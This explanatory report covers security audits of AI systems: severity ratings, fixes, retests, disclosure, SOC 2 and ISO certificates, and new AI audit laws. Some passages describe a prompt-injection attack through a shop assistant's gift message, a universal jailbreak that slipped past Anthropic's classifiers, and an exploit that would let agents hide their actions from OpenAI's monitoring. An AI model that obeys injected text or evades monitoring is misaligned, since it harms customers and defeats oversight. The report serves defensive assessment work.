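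Clients could reduce this risk by having a second firm repeat some tests in an environment it has built, but few firms can do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept working with Irregular, which is reasonable if they now check the isolation of its test environments themselves. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

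The same shortage affects the investigations. METR helped to examine the Hugging Face breach, has an eight-week agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and is discussing a review of UK AISI's. If METR's methods miss a kind of problem, all three inquiries may miss it.

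## Acting on the findings

After an assessment, the system's owner reproduces the fault behind each finding, rates its severity, fixes it and asks an outsider to retest the fix. Somebody then has to correct the threat model, tell the people who rely on the system, and decide in writing whether to accept any remaining risk.

### Reproducing the fault

The owner's engineers need to reproduce the fault, both to rule out a mistake by the assessor and to have a test for the fix. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that the company's reports of flaws in other people's software typically include a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps or a small program to reproduce the flaw. A security engineer who did not find the flaw checks the report before it goes out. An owner can ask its own assessor for the same things.

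An attack on an AI product may work only sometimes, so an engineer should not close a finding as a false alarm after a few failed attempts to reproduce it. The engineer should use the same model version and settings as the tester, and make at least as many attempts.

### Rating its severity

A severity rating helps the owner decide what to fix first. Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which the scorer answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions. In version 4, for example, the scorer chooses whether the attacker needs a network connection, a neighbouring network, local access or physical access, whether the attack's complexity is low or high, and whether it has special requirements (Rapid7, 2023). Other questions cover the privileges the attacker needs and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A calculator turns the answers into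 a base score from 0 to 10.

The base score describes the flaw in general, and Rapid7 warns against using it alone to judge risk. Answering further questions adjusts the score for current threats and the owner's circumstances. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, those circumstances include the importance of the affected system and any controls that limit the damage. For example, suppose the online shop's assistant can be fooled into requesting a £500 refund. The shop can lower the score if its payment program reliably blocks the request.

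CVSS fits poorly when an attack succeeds only sometimes. In version 3, low complexity means that an attacker "can expect repeatable success", in Google Cloud's wording. Version 4 classes unreliable attacks as having special requirements. The definition in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a scoring library, includes attacks that may have to be launched several times, such as those that depend on two operations happening in the right order.

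Either way, the scorer has only two values to choose from. A hijack that works half the time gets the same value as one that works once in a thousand tries. If each try is independent, an attacker has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding within five tries with the first, but only about 63 per cent within a thousand with the second. The value for an unreliable attack can also lower the score even when repeating the attack costs nothing, as when a script sends e-mails all night. The owner should therefore record the measured success rate, the number of attempts and the cost of each try beside the score.

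Scoring each flaw separately can also understate what an attacker could do by combining them. OpenAI says that CAISI at first thought the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a hijack. A score based on that first assessment would have been too low, so the owner should rescore a flaw when somebody finds a new way to use it.

A single rating that combines harm and difficulty can also hide a serious flaw. Phones using WhatsApp's Private Processing accepted any genuine AMD chip, and Trail of Bits rated the severity of this flaw high. Bakos Lang and colleagues also rated its impact high, but they rated its exploitability and overall risk low. An owner who sorted their list by overall risk would see this flaw among 14 low-risk findings.

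### Patch, remove the class of fault, or redesign

A patch is enough when the design is sound and the mistake is in the implementation. Phones using Meta's Private Processing were supposed to check a record, signed by Cloudflare, of the software the server was allowed to run. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that if the server left the record out, the phone skipped the check and connected anyway. This exception was already marked for removal in a code comment. Meta removed it, and the connection now ends if the record is missing.

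Sometimes the owner can remove a whole class of fault. Trail of Bits found that Meta's servers stored AI models as "pickle" files, which can contain code that runs when a program loads them. The company moved to other software, vLLM, which can't load models from pickle files, so Meta didn't have to depend on a scanner to catch hostile code in each file.

If the finding refutes an assumption, the owner may have to withdraw the assumption and redesign the system so that its security does not depend on it. Meta did this on a small scale when it gave the signed records an expiry period. A virtual machine normally gets the time from its host server, but Private Processing treats the host as a possible attacker. A malicious host could turn back the clock to make an old record look current, so the virtual machine now uses the later of the host's time and the time sent by the user's phone.

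Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a larger redesign. Government testers attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to detect and block attempts to get forbidden help from its models. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models, documents on the safeguards' design and direct access to the classifiers' scores. It patched some of the weaknesses they found. But one universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness.

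Anthropic does not say which assumption it gave up, but it had probably assumed that its classifiers would recognise a harmful exchange however the attacker presented it. The account is good evidence that outside testing led to a redesign, because Anthropic had to admit that its earlier design had failed. It is weak evidence that the new design works, because Anthropic gives no success rates from before or after the change. The testers had also recently produced another effective universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

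The shop has the same choice with its hostile gift message. It could block the wording the tester used, which would take an hour and stop only that wording. It could keep gift messages out of the model's prompt, which would close that route for every wording. Or it could assume that hostile text will always reach the model somehow, and let the assistant only propose refunds for a separate program or a member of staff to approve. If a second tester gets past a block by rephrasing the attack, the shop should stop blocking individual wordings.

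### Retesting the fix

In a retest, the assessor repeats the original attack against the live version, then tries variations, because the fix may block only the attack in her report. She also checks that the product still works normally, since a filter that rejects every e-mail would also stop the attacks.

If an attack succeeds only sometimes, testers need to repeat it many times to check whether a fix worked. Suppose it worked six times in 40 before the fix and fails 40 times in a row afterwards. The tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is now below about 7 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, she would need about 300 consecutive failures.

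An owner's claim to have fixed a flaw is weaker evidence if no outsider has checked it. In a pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report on CNA. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

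OpenAI may well be right, since its engineers had a detailed report and a strong reason to act on it. But they may have closed the route the researchers used and missed a similar one. OpenAI's claim also covers only vulnerabilities. The researchers estimated that 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring, and patching the exploits would not by itself bring the rest under monitoring.

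An outside retest can also reveal that the owner and the assessor disagree about what counts as fixed. Meta considered its published log of servers sufficient, but Trail of Bits called it a partial fix, and without the retest the public would have had only Meta's opinion.

### What Meta fixed and what it left

The two WhatsApp audits recorded these outcomes, with some flaws appearing in both:

| Outcome | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
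|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | Not used |
| Not fixed | 8 | 1 |
| Risk accepted | Not used | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 21 |

Meta fixed 57 per cent of Trail of Bits' findings and 76 per cent of NCC's, but comparing these shares is unfair because Trail of Bits reported many more informational findings, which Meta had less reason to fix. Meta sensibly prioritised the more severe findings. It fully resolved ten of the 12 that Trail of Bits rated high or medium and partly resolved the other two. It fully resolved six of the 16 rated low or informational.

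The firms also used different labels for the same decision. Both pointed out that the size of an encrypted message reveals something about its contents. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended padding the messages, which would make them about 12 per cent larger on average. Meta gave both firms almost the same answer, that a sophisticated attacker would learn very little, and only about unidentified users. NCC labelled this an accepted risk, while Trail of Bits labelled it an unresolved finding.

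Meta gave other reasons for leaving flaws unfixed. It kept a version of the encryption library OpenSSL with a known low-severity flaw because the latest version slowed the service significantly and Meta knew of no concrete way to exploit the flaw. It thought attacks based on the timing of requests would become difficult once many people used the service.

Meta's answer on quantum computers is less convincing. An attacker could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if a powerful enough quantum computer became available. Meta replied that it was working on stronger encryption, and that such attacks were unlikely because the service keeps users anonymous and hard to target. Anonymity helps against someone who records traffic inside Meta's network and can't tell whose it is, but an attacker who taps a user's own internet connection already knows whose phone is sending the data. Meta could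 reasonably leave this for later, since nobody is known to have such a computer and Trail of Bits rated the finding informational. It should have given those reasons instead of relying on anonymity.

### Recording an accepted risk

An accepted risk needs a record of who accepted it, why, which defences they relied on and what would reopen the decision. The list of defences matters because several decisions may depend on the same defence.

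In NCC's review, Meta accepted the risks that some software libraries lacked common protections against memory errors and that an intruder could temporarily alter any file in the virtual machine. In both cases, Meta relied partly on a container, a closed-off compartment in which the main program runs. The main program also ran with full administrator rights, a problem NCC counted as fixed because of the container. If an attacker can break out of the container, all three decisions need to be reconsidered.

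The owner should therefore add to the threat model the assumption that an attacker who controls the main program cannot leave its container, and list the three findings beside it. The next assessor will then know to spend more time on this assumption than any one of the findings would justify. The owner should also correct or delete any assumption the assessment refuted, and reconsider the threats that assumption had ruled out.

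### Unpatched flaws in Model Context Protocol software

Meta paid for its audits and wanted to launch a product, but an owner who receives an unsolicited report may act more slowly. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports on flaws that the security firm Alt Security says it found in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this open standard in November 2024 to let AI assistants work with other programs and data. Alt Security says that owners have released fixes for five flaws it has made public, but that many of the dozens more it reported privately still have no fix.

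The firm says most of the flaws come from how developers used the protocol, not from the protocol itself. It did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) confirmed one of the flaws on 27 October 2026. That flaw could have let an attacker bypass certain authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a cloud account.

The number of unpatched flaws is still Alt Security's own claim, and a security firm benefits when businesses worry about security. AWS's confirmation supports the firm's competence but isn't evidence about the other owners. "Dozens" and "many" are too vague for an independent estimate of the repair rate, which would require knowing how many flaws were reported, how many were fixed and how long each owner had had to fix them.

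Noa Hen, co-founder of Alt Security, says businesses receive so many reports of flaws that they can't fix them all. This is plausible, because finding flaws has become quicker, while each owner still has to understand the report, write a fix and test it. The researchers began their search by hand and then used AI to speed it up, and one of them said it took three days.

### Telling the people who rely on the system

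When customers install the software themselves, a fix protects them only after they install it, so AWS's bulletin advised users to upgrade. When the owner runs the service, as Meta does, it can apply the fix itself, but customers may still have to act on what happened before then. If the shop's assistant could have revealed other people's orders for six months, the shop should search its logs for signs of misuse and tell the affected customers what it found, including whether the logs are too incomplete to be sure.

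The owner should also tell customers about a false assumption it can't fix soon. A business that knows that its provider's filter often misses hidden instructions can keep the assistant away from its payroll. If the provider says nothing until it has a better filter, the business won't know to take that precaution.

### What a public report should contain

A reader who must decide whether to rely on a system needs:

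- the threat model, the scope and the main exclusions
- the version tested, the dates and the number of person-days
- the access the owner granted and refused
- the attacks that failed, with the number of attempts
- every finding, with harm and difficulty rated separately
- the status of each fix, with who checked it and when
- the owner's reasons for leaving any finding open

The two WhatsApp reports contain much of this. Bakos Lang and colleagues date each retest, and Trail of Bits gives Meta's internal reference number for most of the code changes it checked. Outsiders can't look up these numbers, but a later auditor with access to Meta's code could use them to find the exact changes.

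The owner can reasonably withhold passwords, personal data, the wording of a jailbreak and working attack code for an unfixed flaw. NCC's report blacks out some file paths but leaves the surrounding code readable, so a reader can still follow the argument. Anthropic's post describes types of attack without printing the text that worked. The owner has much less reason to hide the number of findings, their severity or whether they are fixed, and the assessor should be free to say that something has been left out.

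A report is also more useful if it appears soon after the work. Trail of Bits' final report is dated 26 August 2025, but it became public more than seven months later, on 7 April 2026, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026). The same article says that Meta addressed all the issues before release, although Trail of Bits lists eight as unresolved. "Addressed" may have meant only that Meta replied to each issue, but many readers will have taken it to mean "fixed".

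The public often learns of outside tests of AI models from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer decides how much to say about outside tests, and a short summary can leave out most of the items in the list above. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, a web page rather than a system card, names UK AISI, CAISI and METR as outside testers in one sentence but does not say what they found. Anthropic's post of September 2025 is much better, since it describes the types of weakness and some of the changes, but it gives no number of attempts and no retest results. UK AISI refers readers to the posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, so much of the public account of these tests comes from the companies whose safeguards failed. A customer who finds such a summary in a system card can ask the developer which version the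 outsiders tested, what access they had, and whether they wrote or approved the passage.

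## Certificates and audits required by law

Few customers will read a full audit report for every supplier, so companies ask one another for a standard document from an outside auditor, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Lawmakers have also begun to require the largest AI developers to hire auditors. In both cases the auditor mostly checks whether a company keeps commitments it wrote itself, so a company can do well in the audit even if its threat model is wrong.

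### What SOC 2 and ISO auditors check

An accountancy firm writes a SOC 2 report under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The audited company describes its system and its controls, the measures meant to keep the system secure, such as closing employees' accounts on the day they leave. The auditor judges whether the controls satisfy the AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

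ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its risks. The organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls, and explains which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it uses and which it leaves out. An auditor from a certification body checks that this process exists and that staff follow it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to developing and using AI, and adds an assessment of how an AI system may affect people.

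The organisation first lists the risks it thinks matter. A good auditor will challenge an obvious omission, but neither standard requires the auditor to attack the system to check whether the list is complete. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the organisation keeps a list of risks and acts on it, but much weaker evidence that the list is right.

### A control that works and an assumption that fails

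Suppose that every quarter, a manager at the online shop with the refund assistant reviews who can read the order database and removes any unneeded access. To test this control, the auditor asks for the last four reviews, picks 25 accounts and compares them with staff records. She finds that the manager removed two former employees' access on time, and the control passes. The list also includes the account that the assistant's program uses, which the manager has correctly marked "needed".

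The control depends on the assumption that whoever directs an account is the person or program the shop gave it to. This is false for the assistant, because a customer who types a hostile instruction into a gift message may be able to make it request other people's orders through an account that the manager rightly approved. Reviewing the list every week wouldn't help, because the manager would correctly approve the account each time. A penetration tester with two customer accounts might find the fault in an afternoon.

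An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is more likely to ask about hostile text, because the standard covers AI. But if the shop's list of risks names the e-mail filter as the control for prompt injection, the auditor may only confirm that the filter is on and that somebody reads its logs. The shop has to hire someone to attempt an adaptive attack to learn whether the filter stops it.

An audit's scope can also mislead customers. A SOC 2 report may exclude the controls of the company's suppliers, and an ISO certificate may cover only one office or product. Moore's test with planted secrets showed how far a prompt can travel through marketplaces, resellers and hosts. A valid report on the company that bills the customer might therefore cover none of the computers that process the prompt.

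### What certificates do well

Anderson found that most cash-machine frauds came from implementation errors and management failures. Auditors of controls look for faults of this kind, such as accounts that nobody closed, keys that one person can copy and backups that nobody has tried to restore. If a former employee's password still works, an attacker can use it to get in without a sophisticated technique.

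Buyers can also compare certified suppliers more easily, because auditors assess them against the same criteria. The comparison is still rough, since two companies may meet the same criterion with controls of very different strength.

National accreditation bodies assess firms that issue ISO certificates, and accountants who sign SOC 2 reports need a licence and undergo peer review. Buyers should check that an ISO certificate comes from an accredited firm, because unaccredited firms can sell certificates too. An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, and auditors visit at least once a year, so the company has to keep meeting the standard after the first audit.

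*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune, describes a newer scheme offered jointly by the AICPA and AIUC, an insurance and certification company. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes technical tests, repeated every quarter. Such tests might catch the shop's gift message, but their value will depend on whether the testers adapt their attacks to each product.

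A buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report rather than accept a logo on a website. The report lists the tests, any exceptions the auditor found, and what customers must do themselves for the controls to work. The shop could easily overlook its own responsibilities when it connects a supplier's model to its database.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. California followed in September with two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The European Union's older rules combine duties in the AI Act with a voluntary Code of Practice that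 developers can follow to show that they comply.

| | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | Developers of the most capable general models, if they sign the Code | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Any company that commissions an audit | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
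| By whom | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors, some with a state designation | An outside auditor or evaluator, not further defined |
| How often | Before release, and when the risk assessment needs updating | Every year | Not stated | Not stated |
| Against what | The developer's own risk limits and security goal | The act and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether controls operate as intended |
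| With what access | Adequate access, information and time | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | No right of access, but the report must list gaps | Not stated |
| Who sees the result | The European Commission, and sometimes the public in summary | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |
| Status | Duties began in August 2025; the Code is voluntary | Audits begin in 2028 | Designation criteria due by 2028; registration compulsory from 2029 | Signed, voluntary |

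New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no column because it requires no audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois closely followed the New York act and California's earlier SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that the New York and California laws ask developers to describe how they use third parties. A developer that uses very little outside testing could comply by describing it accurately.

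### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also hire an auditor every year and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the risks of using models inside the company and the protection of unreleased model weights, but the developer decides how strong that protection should be.

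The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and explains any material deviation. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe her methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer chooses and pays her, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. The act doesn't require the developer to change auditors after some years.

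The Illinois act gives the auditor wide access, although the developer may require her to read documents on its premises and forbid her to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe their nature and the reasons for them. Officials who ask for the report may also get a redacted copy. METR and OpenAI agreed on a better arrangement for their Hugging Face report, which allowed the investigators to tell readers whether anything important was missing. The Illinois act does not expressly give auditors that right.

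The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

The act concerns catastrophes, so the online shop should not treat such an audit as evidence about how its customers' data is handled. If a model provider's framework doesn't cover prompts, the provider could keep every prompt for years without breaking it.

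### California: rules for the auditors

From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must first register with the state, according to the enacted text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The shop's penetration tester therefore wouldn't have to register for an ordinary test of the refund limit.

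To register, a firm supplies its contact details, certifications and operating procedure, and a description of its services in up to 500 words, but it is not examined. The state must publish a notice that it does not endorse anyone on the list, though it can investigate complaints and remove a firm.

The independence rules are more demanding. A firm can't audit a system it helped to build, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work there can pursue a job as soon as the audit is finished.

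The provision most useful to readers requires the auditor to describe the limits of her work, including anything in scope that she did not assess and any material gap in her access. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards, if the report covers the required subject. The report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

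SB 813 instructs the state to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and under the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an auditor. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments of a system under an "advanced safety standard". The final definition keeps only audits of controls needed for legal compliance, though a designated auditor could still do the second kind of assessment for a client who wants it.

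Virginia may go further by licensing AI auditors. Its legislators have asked a commission to recommend how to do so, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for AI regulation and advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures.

### The European Union: naming the attackers

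The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The act itself does not require an outside evaluator.

Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own evaluations. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more.

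The chapter also asks developers to define a security goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop, including company insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Specifying these attackers is an important part of a threat model. The chapter lists outside security reviews among the ways to check that the defences meet the goal.

For many other systems, the EU relies on providers to assess their own compliance. The CV-scoring system described at the start would count as high-risk because it affects who gets a job. When the duties for high-risk systems take effect, its provider will have to protect it against attacks on the model, but normally won't need an outside body to check its compliance.

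### The White House accord

The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: measures that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those measures, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. It creates no regulatory duty, but President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

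The outside assessor judges whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The assessor therefore measures them against what the company intended.

### Would these audits expose a false assumption?

Suppose a developer promises that nobody can export its model weights without approval from two managers. The developer assumes that the export tool is the only way to get the weights out, but an engineer can also restore last night's backup on a computer outside the protected network and copy them from there.

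An Illinois auditor might examine every export for a year and find two approvals each time. The developer has kept its promise, so she can report compliance without learning of the backup. If the framework also promised a yearly penetration test of the weights' protection, she would have to check that the test took place, and the tester might find the backup. The act requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, but they choose which tests to promise. The law can therefore expose a false assumption this way only if the developer promised the right test.

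This also rewards developers for making vague promises. A promise of a test by named experts every six months is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate testing." Because frameworks are public, customers and journalists can at least notice which developers promise little.

A Californian audit would have the same weakness, although the auditor would have to mention the backups if they were within her scope and she had not examined them. Under the accord, an assessor could correctly report that the export tool operates as intended. The accord is stronger on hacking because companies also commit to a result, which is to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. One break-in like those during the 2026 tests would show that a company had not met this commitment, however well its controls had followed the plan.

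The European Code comes closest to testing the assumption. If the developer's security goal includes dishonest employees, a reviewer can ask for an ordinary engineer's account and try to get the weights out. She could try routes other than the export tool, because the goal is defined by an attacker rather than a control. But the developer sets the goal, and nothing guarantees that the reviewer will have enough time or access to find the backup.

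A client who wants the threat model itself tested can add that to the contract for any of these audits. The contract could require the auditor to list the assumptions behind each promise before checking whether the company kept it.

### Too few auditors

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role because, he argues, it can't audit a job that none of its members understands. Few firms could audit a frontier developer by this standard today. Chiodo also wants auditors to have access to staff, since a million documents can leave them no better off than none.

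The shortage may matter less at first than it seems, because few companies meet both Illinois thresholds and audits start only in 2028. The law also lets an audit firm hire outside specialists, so it doesn't need to employ every expert. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so a firm could qualify to audit the protection of model weights without claiming to understand biological weapons. They also warn against increasing the supply of auditors if quality would suffer.

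Auditors who return to the same company every year may also become reluctant to criticise its staff. Chiodo fears that evaluators who work inside a company will make friends there and find it hard to criticise them, an arrangement that Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called a recipe for "cultural capture". Annual auditors face less of this pressure because they leave between visits, and requiring developers to change auditors every few years would reduce it further. Such a rule would be hard to follow now because so few firms are qualified.

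### Immature standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but the profession has little experience applying them to the safety of frontier models. California requires recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor could satisfy both laws with a method that misses important risks.

Good standards could take years to develop, and auditors learn partly by doing audits. The Illinois requirement to describe the method will help readers compare how different firms worked. Setting a detailed standard now could do harm, because companies would prepare for its tests and neglect attacks that its writers didn't foresee. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". They suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects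 the firms that audit listed companies in the United States.

The Transparency Coalition relies more on reputation. It notes that the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But fear of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving them, and Congress created the oversight board after the scandal. The example therefore supports inspecting auditors more than relying on their concern for their reputation.

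Desai makes a similar case against the accord. She argues that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could fulfil the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. The accord's wording supports her argument. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

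Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses. Rules that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman work and could exclude some of its competitors, as well as academics, non-profits and government testers, who found many of the flaws described in earlier sections. Her criticism may still be right, but the risk of excluding capable testers is a reason to let assessors qualify either by holding a certificate or by showing that they can find flaws. Desai accepts that neither technical skill nor experience in assurance qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, and that a very expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

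### Audits as a shield from liability

A company sued over harm from an AI system could show the court a favourable audit and argue that it took reasonable care. SB 813 limits this defence by making the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to follow one of the new standards does not by itself create liability. The Illinois act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights and remedies intact.

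An audit should carry some weight in court, because otherwise a company would gain less from commissioning one. But a judge or jury might mistake a narrow audit for a broad one. A lawyer for the injured person could respond by pointing to the audit's scope and the auditor's statement of what she did not assess. In the backup case, that statement might show that nobody had looked for a second way to copy the weights.
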